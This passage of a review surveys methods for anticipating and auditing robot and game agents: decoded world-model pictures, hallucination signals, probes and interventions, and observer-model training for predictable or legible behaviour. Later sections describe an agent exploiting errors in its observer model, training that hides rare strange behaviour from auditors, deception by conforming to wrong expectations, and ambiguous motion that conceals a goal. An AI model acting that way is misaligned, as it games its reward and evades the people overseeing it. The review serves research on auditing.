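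They attribute every difference between the real and re-encoded images to the decoder, but the encoder may have dropped the missing detail, in which case no decoder could restore it. Distinguishing these cases requires a test that does not rely on the decoder's images, such as Hegde and colleagues' linear probes. If a probe can recover the ball's position from the latent state, the decoder is at fault. Otherwise, the encoder probably left the ball out, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

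Hegde and colleagues also show what a decoder does with missing information. They froze LeWAM, trained a decoder on it, and looked at the decoded predictions. In the block-pushing task, the distractors almost disappeared from the pictures, as the probes had suggested they would. In a task where a robot arm lifts an object, the decoder sometimes drew the distracting boxes in the wrong place. The boxes had been in every training scene, so the decoder could learn to draw them even without information about their position. An auditor would see a solid object that the agent's latent state does not record. The cleaning robot's film might show every chair in its usual position even on a day when the power cable drags one across the room.

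*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an even more misleading case. Hansen and Wang trained a large video-predicting model on 200 simulated tasks and then showed it a new maze. The decoded picture had the agent and the goal in the right places, but the walls came from a different maze in the training data. The model then predicted the agent's movements through the wrong maze. The picture doesn't look blurred or broken, so someone who had not memorised the real maze could easily miss the substitution.

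Planning can make wrong predictions look better than right ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searches for a sequence of intermediate latent states, or subgoals, leading to its goal. They compared two-stage predictions based on actions from real recordings with predictions based on the plans the agent's search chose.

| Error of the predicted state | Real recorded actions | Plans chosen by search |
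|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| After the second stage | 0.216 | 0.011 |

The search selects the plan that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, even when the plan only looks good because the model is wrong. A film of the chosen plan would therefore show the agent finishing almost exactly at the goal, but the steps leading there would be unreliable. When Hegde and colleagues searched freely over actions using their models, this problem reduced success to between 3% and 8%. RPC's policy acts without such a search, so the problem would affect it only if someone added a planner.

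### Warnings before the future arrives

The three-row comparison is possible only after the agent has acted, because the top row shows what actually happened. An auditor who wants to stop an agent in time needs to know before it acts whether the predicted film is reliable.

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals. One decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result has moved:

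u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The other two signals measure how much a prediction changes while the model is still refining it, and how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. The researchers corrected for the amount of movement in each scene, then compared each signal with the quality of the predicted video on 9,000 test sequences. All three had rank correlations of about −0.8 with quality, so a higher signal usually meant lower-quality video.

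The wrong maze could in principle pass the re-encoding check. If the decoder draws a complete maze from the training data, encoding that picture might return almost the same latent state. In practice, the signal did respond to unfamiliar scenes, averaging 3.86 on ten unseen tasks and falling to about 1.1 after further training on 50 runs per task. Hansen and Wang conclude that most such failures come from gaps in the training data. Their model's predictions also barely changed when the action changed, a fault that no single picture reveals. An auditor can check for this by entering different actions and seeing whether the film stays the same.

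*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to assess whether a predicted latent state could follow from the current one. The network learned from real transitions and needed no examples labelled as errors. When given one prediction from the more accurate half and one from the less accurate half, it rated the less accurate one as more suspicious 80% of the time in one navigation task and 69% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also highlight the parts of the image most likely to be wrong, even 17 steps into a prediction, when the predicted agent had entered a part of the maze that the real one never visited.

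This would help an auditor spot a film that shows a robot driving through a wall, but not one that shows it turning left at a junction where it actually turns right, because both turns are possible. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a valid alternative future from the true one. They also tried checking whether the action matched the predicted result, but that detector did no better than chance. The wrong turn may be the more important mistake for someone trying to anticipate an agent.

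### Whether pictures and explanations help people

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested decoded pictures on people with no expertise in AI. Their agents used DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer that already includes a decoder. Each agent had learned to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world, using a fictional recipe that might include lava or milk straight from a cow. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed.

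The pictures showed how the surroundings would have needed to look for the agent to do the right thing. To produce them, Singh and colleagues trained a second, reverse model that predicts the earlier state from an action and the state that followed. A person names the action they wanted, the ordinary model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse model uses both to predict the state that would have come before the action.

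The 70 participants watched videos of the failures and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 of them, every snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose an object and a description of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

| What had changed | Correct with expected-state pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
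| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All answers | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The improvement was large and statistically significant in all four scenarios, and people with the extra pictures took no longer to answer. This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a decoded latent state. But the researchers had trained each agent in a single layout so that it would overfit and any change would confuse it. The expected state therefore probably resembled the original layout, so the task became spotting the difference between two pictures. The other group never saw the original layout, and an ordinary picture of it might have helped them just as much, without any model of the agent.

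The participants had also watched the agent fail. To anticipate its behaviour, they would have to look at the altered kitchen and the expected one and say, before the video started, what the agent would do. Someone could be good at finding the missing object afterwards and still not foresee whether the agent would stop, wander off or make the coffee without it.

Verbal explanations have passed a test closer to anticipation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They trained a decision tree to copy the agent's choices, took the branch that applied to the current situation, and had a language model turn it into ordinary sentences. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation, and predicted it again.

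The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. The explanations did about as well as ones written by a human expert. They did far better than stiff template sentences describing the same branch of the tree, so the wording mattered as well as the content.

When the language model explained the agent's behaviour from recordings instead of the tree, people's odds of predicting it correctly were about a fourteenth of those with the tree-based explanations. Together, the two ratios suggest that people would have done better with no explanation. The language model's explanations tended to be based on the assumption that a rescue robot would rescue people as soon as it could. When an agent explored every room first, the explanations of its ambiguous moves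 identified its strategy in none of 20 cases with only recordings, and in 90% with the tree.

Participants rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally helpful, and their judgements of which explanations contained false statements were not significantly related to which ones did. In interviews, some said they preferred an explanation even though it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. If people judge decoded pictures as leniently, asking them whether a film looks right will not be a reliable check.

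A branch of the tree covers the choice the agent is making now, so the tree-based explanations contained little about what came next when the agent was about to finish clearing a pile of rubble. In such cases, a language model that used the explanation to predict the agent's next action was right only 40% of the time.

### Checking that a readout is what the agent uses

Zhang and colleagues' tree copies the agent's behaviour without using its internal state, so an explanation drawn from the tree can lead to the right prediction for the wrong reason. A decoded picture comes from the agent's own latent state, but the policy may not respond to what the picture shows. One way to test this is to change the latent state and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

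In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues mapped the route an agent intended to take in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent had no separate model of the game. The researchers trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from the agent's activations (the numbers its network computes while running): the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed the map. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probes gave a different route, the agent usually followed the new one.

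The result rules out that the probes had merely found something correlated with the agent's choices. The map is also directly useful to an auditor because it shows where the agent is going to move as well as what it has noticed. However, Sokoban is a convenient case because its small grid makes it obvious what researchers should ask about each square.

In a related experiment, Caselli and colleagues decoded their block-pushing agent's subgoals into pictures, which were smudged and showed the block in no definite place. When they replaced these subgoals with latent states from a real successful run, the agent reached its goal in 73.3% of attempts, compared with 38.7% when it used its own. The agent was therefore acting on the subgoals, and the smudged pictures reflected a real fault in its plans.

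A self-predictable policy would allow a similar test, because RPC's agents act on a predicted latent state whenever an observation is missing. Researchers could withhold one observation from the driving agent and replace the predicted state with one that decodes to a picture of a car close ahead. If the agent slows down, the picture shows something that affects its driving. If it keeps the same speed, the picture may show a car that has no effect on the policy. The replacement state would have to be one the agent could plausibly reach, since an unfamiliar state might cause erratic driving whatever the picture showed.

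## Training the agent against a model of the observer

Named features and decoded pictures help people form better expectations of an agent. Developers could also start from the expectations people already have and train the agent to meet them. This requires an observer model, p_H, that covers whatever the agent might visibly do. At each step the agent would receive

r + λ log₂ p_H(x)

where r is the task reward, x is what the agent visibly does, and λ is the price of a bit. The agent loses reward in proportion to the observer's surprise, which it can reduce by becoming more regular or by moving closer to what people expect. Developers could use this penalty alongside RPC's own.

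This penalty, unlike RPC's, would apply to a robot that passed each pillar on a random side, because the observer model has to predict the action itself. It would also apply to dragging a chair if the observer model included the furniture.

### What the four-route robot gives up

Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 points for a trip through an open corridor and 8 for a trip through one where cleaners slow it down. The cleaning schedule leaves one of the four corridors open at a time, in rotation. The onlooker doesn't know the schedule, and expects the robot to take the shortest route with 70% probability and each of the others with 10%.

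| Average per trip | Robot follows the schedule | Robot always takes the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 8.5 |
| Onlooker's surprise, in bits | 2.62 | 0.51 |
| Changed reward at λ = 0.5 | 8.69 | 8.24 |
| Changed reward at λ = 1 | 7.38 | 7.99 |

Once the penalty exceeds about 0.71 points per bit, the robot does better by always taking the shortest route. It then earns 15% less task reward but saves the onlooker 2.1 bits per trip.

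If all four routes were equally good for the task, penalising total surprise would make the robot take the most expected route every time. Penalising only the mismatch, the part of the surprise due to wrong expectations, would make it copy the onlooker's odds instead. It would take the shortest route 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random, leaving the onlooker with an average of 1.36 bits of surprise per trip.

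The weight given to predictability could also vary with the situation. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot prioritise predictable motion when it is unsure how nearby people will move, and speed when it is surer and has enough room.

### Plans that people can label

Explicable planning applies a similar trade-off to whole plans. Zhang and colleagues, who used the example of a robot breaking light bulbs to darken a room, look for the plan that minimises

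cost(plan) + α × dist(plan, expected plan)

where α sets how much closeness to the expected plan matters. The expected plan exists only in people's heads, so the method estimates the distance from the task labels that people give to the actions in example plans. A statistical model of sequences, called a conditional random field, learns from these to predict how people would label a new plan.

The researchers tested this on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, but people couldn't tell them from the light ones, so a plan that saved effort could look roundabout. The training set contained only 23 different plans. On eight new problems, 13 people could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans, compared with 77.8% in the plans that took the least effort. They also rated the explicable plans easier to understand, at 9.65 out of 10 compared with 6.92.

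In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) built their observer model for a simulated self-driving car from a questionnaire. Twenty licensed drivers answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and marked which actions they found explicable in a set of 40 plans. This produced 159 scored examples. A learned formula predicted a new plan's score from how far its actions, its states and the links between its actions differed from those of the expected plan.

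On each of 13 new driving problems, test participants gave the explicable plan a higher average score than the most efficient plan. Seven of the 13 explicable plans were less efficient. In a second test, a delivery robot carried drinks and electronic devices on separate trips because people would worry about a spill. None of its explicable plans was as efficient as possible.

Distance from the expected plan is only a rough measure of surprise. Sreedharan and colleagues showed 34 people a robot's path on two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes to the goal. People found the path more surprising on that map, where the robot had passed up more routes that were closer to what they expected. An observer model that assigns probabilities can capture this, because each plausible alternative lowers the probability of the others.

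People's expectations also change while they watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) therefore compares each part of a plan with what the observer would expect after seeing the actions so far. According to the paper, this method fails when the person and the robot do not share the same space of possible models. A self-predictable policy with its own learned features could easily have this problem, so its observer model would have to describe visible behaviour rather than latent states.

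### Exaggeration within a limit

A robot can also use an observer model to make its goal obvious. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, look for the path ξ that maximises legibility while keeping its cost below a limit:

maximise legibility(ξ), subject to C[ξ] ≤ β

C measures how inefficient a path looks to the observer. Without the limit on C, a robot choosing between two objects can keep raising its score by swinging further away from the wrong one. Once the path reaches the limit, the method increases legibility − λC. C differs from the observer's surprise only by a constant, so this formula is the changed reward with early recognition of the goal in place of the task reward.

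To find a good limit β, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven values with 297 people. Each person watched a dot move along one path towards one of two goals and stopped the video once they were confident which goal it was heading for. Scores combining speed and accuracy rose until β reached 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more accurate and more confident at 40 than at 320, where more of them suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers point out that the limit only keeps the robot away from paths where the observer model is likely to be wrong, and doesn't correct the model itself.

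A path that makes the agent's goal clear may not be the path an observer expects. In one example, the most legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that rules out the other goal. This path would be worse for someone who already knows the goal and is worried about a collision.

The same conflict appears in a recent method for robot arms that people steer with a joystick. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot guess which object the user wanted and then choose the action a that maximises

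Q(a) + λ [log π_H(a | θ*) − log max π_H(a | θ)]

Q(a) is higher the closer the action brings the arm to the guessed object, θ*. π_H is the probability that a person would take the action if they wanted a given object, and the maximum is over all the other objects, θ. If an action's probability is 1/2 for the guessed object and the maximum for the others is 1/4, the difference in the brackets is 1 bit. A strange action with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000 scores 6.6 bits, although hardly anyone would expect it. The changed reward would use only the first logarithm, so it would score the ordinary action higher.

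Twenty people tried the method in a simulation, which was paused halfway so they could say which of two objects the robot had guessed. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, and 96% or 99% of the time with legible assistance, depending on λ. Some found the robot too assertive at the higher λ. In a test with a real arm, 15 people used 27% less joystick effort, but the task took 12% longer. These results are good evidence that motion can show people what a robot has inferred. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confident and wrong, and they warn that its assertive movements could then be harder for the user to ignore.

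### Learning the observer from examples

The motion planners described so far use formulas that researchers chose by hand. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, proposed learning the observer model from people's guesses. People watch a path and say which goal they think the robot has, and the model learns to predict the share of guesses for each goal. A neural network, V, scores every point on the path by its position relative to a goal. The scores add up to a total for each goal, and the totals become probabilities:

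P(g | ξ) = exp(total for g) / sum of exp(total) over all goals

If there are two goals, with totals of 2 and 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will guess the first.

The labels in the experiments came from four existing formulas, not from human guesses. After training on 100,000 simulated paths, the model was 88% to 100% accurate on new ones. This shows that the method can learn several kinds of observer, but not that it has learned a real one. Reaching 80% accuracy took about 10,000 examples, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label. If ten people guessed the goal in each of 10,000 ten-second videos, they would need about 280 hours of viewing in total.

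SLOT-V also predicts the goal from the path, whereas the changed reward requires the probability of the path. It scores evenly spaced points without their timing, so it gives a slow reach and a lunge along the same path the same score.

Newer methods use generative models, which learn to produce many different movements and can then be steered towards one style. Shi and colleagues built one with a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion, which hides the robot's goal, to 1 for the most legible, which reveals it. The model represents the observer with a formula that estimates the goal from the robot's current position alone. The researchers suggest that ambiguity could be useful against an adversary, so an auditor would want to know which way the developers had set it.

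Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, make a robot exaggerate its movements only when another object is close enough to its path to cause confusion. They trained it on 200 computer-generated demonstrations per task, then trained one add-on module on the most legible fifth and another on the most efficient fifth. In a block-reaching task with confusable objects, the score for keeping away from the wrong object rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. When confusion was unlikely, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

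These scores are calculated from formulas, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. Switching between styles could itself surprise people. For example, moving a block by a centimetre might change a straight reach into a curved one, and an observer who didn't know the rule would have no reason to expect the difference.

### When the observer model is wrong

An observer model fitted to ordinary situations can be badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose researchers fit a model to people's answers about what a hospital robot should do in clear corridors. When a trolley blocks the robot's way during training, people would expect it to stop. But the model has no examples of blocked corridors, and it assigns a probability of 90% to squeezing past and 1% to stopping. The penalty for unpredictable behaviour is then 0.15 bits for squeezing past and 6.6 bits for stopping,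 so it encourages the action people would find more surprising.

Training makes errors in the observer model more serious, because the agent earns reward by exploiting them. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing robots with blocked views, delays, ambiguous goals and conditions missing from the fitting data. In untested conditions, they want the robot to fall back on simple, recognisable behaviour. For the hospital robot, this could mean stopping whenever the situation looks unfamiliar, whatever the observer model predicts.

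Researchers can also introduce errors when they turn people's answers into a model. According to the table of questionnaire results in Kulkarni and colleagues' paper, 15 of the 20 drivers wanted the car to wait at a four-way stop until the junction was clear, and 5 wanted it to take its turn. According to the text, however, the drivers agreed that the car should take its turn, and the researchers built the observer model accordingly. Either the table or the text must have the answers reversed. If the table is right, the car learned to meet the minority's expectations.

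Even a model that correctly captures what most people expect does not fit everyone. The drivers split almost evenly on two of the eight questions, including whether the car should signal when it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and the researchers left both out of the model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) reports that people seemed to fall into two groups when they saw inexplicable plans, one more cautious and more willing to ask for an explanation. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) suggests learning for each person how much the robot should change its plan and how much it should explain.

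Using several observer models helps to reveal such disagreements, but training on all of them can fail to reward consistent behaviour. Suppose half the people in a corridor are 90% sure that a robot will pass on the left, and the other half are 90% sure that it will pass on the right. A robot that always keeps left surprises the first group by 0.15 bits and the second by 3.3 bits. A robot that chooses a side at random surprises both groups by an average of 1.7 bits. The average over everyone is the same for both robots, so the penalty does not favour the consistent one. Minimising the surprise of the worse-off group would even favour the random robot, although people could learn to anticipate the consistent one.

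### Expected behaviour with unexpected reasons

The changed reward affects only the behaviour that observers see. For the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a penalty for surprising people would have been close to zero in ordinary games, so it would not have corrected the mistake. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme possibility that an agent deceives people by conforming to their wrong expectations.

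Training can also remove the odd behaviour that would have alerted an auditor. Suppose a hidden rule makes a robot behave strangely on 100 of every 10,000 trips, and the observer model covers the situations in 90 of these. An auditor who watches 300 random trips has a 95% chance of seeing at least one strange trip. If training corrects only the 90 that the model covers, the chance falls to 26%. The robot is less surprising on average, but its remaining strange behaviour occurs in situations nobody thought to ask about.

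People may then trust the agent too much. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people complied with irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. Pagliarani and colleagues are most concerned about overconfidence that develops after many uneventful interactions, which single-session studies cannot detect.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether clearer motion helps people catch a robot's mistakes. Sixty people watched a robot arm try to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person supervised 64 attempts and could push the arm to correct it. The robot was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of attempts, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. The style of motion had no significant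 effect on how well people judged whether the robot needed correcting, but with only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The paper's figures for missed failures conflict with its other results. It reports that people missed 11.3% of failures by the robot that usually failed and 2.8% of failures by the robot that usually succeeded, which would count against overtrust. If people missed 11.3% of the first robot's 48 failures, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone should have been failures, but the paper gives 4.1%. The figures roughly agree if the labels of the two robots are swapped. People would then have missed more failures by the robot that usually succeeded, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted. Until someone resolves this conflict, the experiment is poor evidence for or against overtrust.

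### Reporting surprise without training on it

Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring people's surprise without including the result in the reward. An observer model that was not used in training provides a fairer test of the finished agent. If average surprise is 0.5 bits under the training model but 2 bits under a separate model fitted to different people, the agent has probably learned to suit the training model. The separate model no longer provides a fair test if developers keep revising the agent until it scores well.

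Tests with new people are still necessary, because two observer models can share the same mistake. These tests are most useful when they target rare situations, such as a robot meeting a blocked corridor, because tests on ordinary trips provide no evidence about those situations. If researchers show 30 people the blocked corridor and none is surprised, the researchers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten similar people would be.

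Developers who report the mismatch cost can also choose how to reduce it. The parcel robot that follows the cleaning schedule has a mismatch cost of 2.62 bits. Its developers could make it take the shortest route, which would lose it 1.5 points per trip, or they could put the schedule on the wall. Someone who read the schedule would know which corridor was open and could predict every trip, and the robot would keep its full reward. Kulkarni and colleagues note that explanations take mental effort, particularly in urgent work, and that some settings don't allow them. An explicable plan is more useful in those cases.

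Nobody can explain a behaviour without knowing the reason for it. With a self-predictable policy, that reason may be an unnamed feature of the latent state, and it may then be easier to train the agent to behave differently than to explain its behaviour.

### The human data each remedy needs

| Remedy | What people have to provide | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | A list of objects and properties, and code for the relations between them | A new task that depends on something nobody named |
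| Decoded pictures | No labels, because recorded observations serve as the targets | Retraining that changes the agent's latent states |
| Observer model | Labels, guesses or demonstrations from people like the future observers | New situations, or people whose expectations have changed |

An observer model needs data from many people, because its purpose is to represent what they expect, whereas a few experts can supply named features, as Delfosse and colleagues did for their Atari agents. The amount of data has ranged from 23 labelled plans for the tower-building robot to about 10,000 labelled paths for SLOT-V. The small data sets were enough because the tasks had few possible actions and the researchers had already described the situations in words. Learning from camera images and continuous movement would probably take far more data.

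Observer data has an advantage over a decoder because it describes people rather than the agent, so developers can reuse it after retraining or even replacing the agent. It is most likely to become inaccurate as people gain experience with the agent. People who had watched HERB reach for one object judged its next reach differently, so an observer model fitted to newcomers may be wrong about staff who have worked beside a robot for a month.
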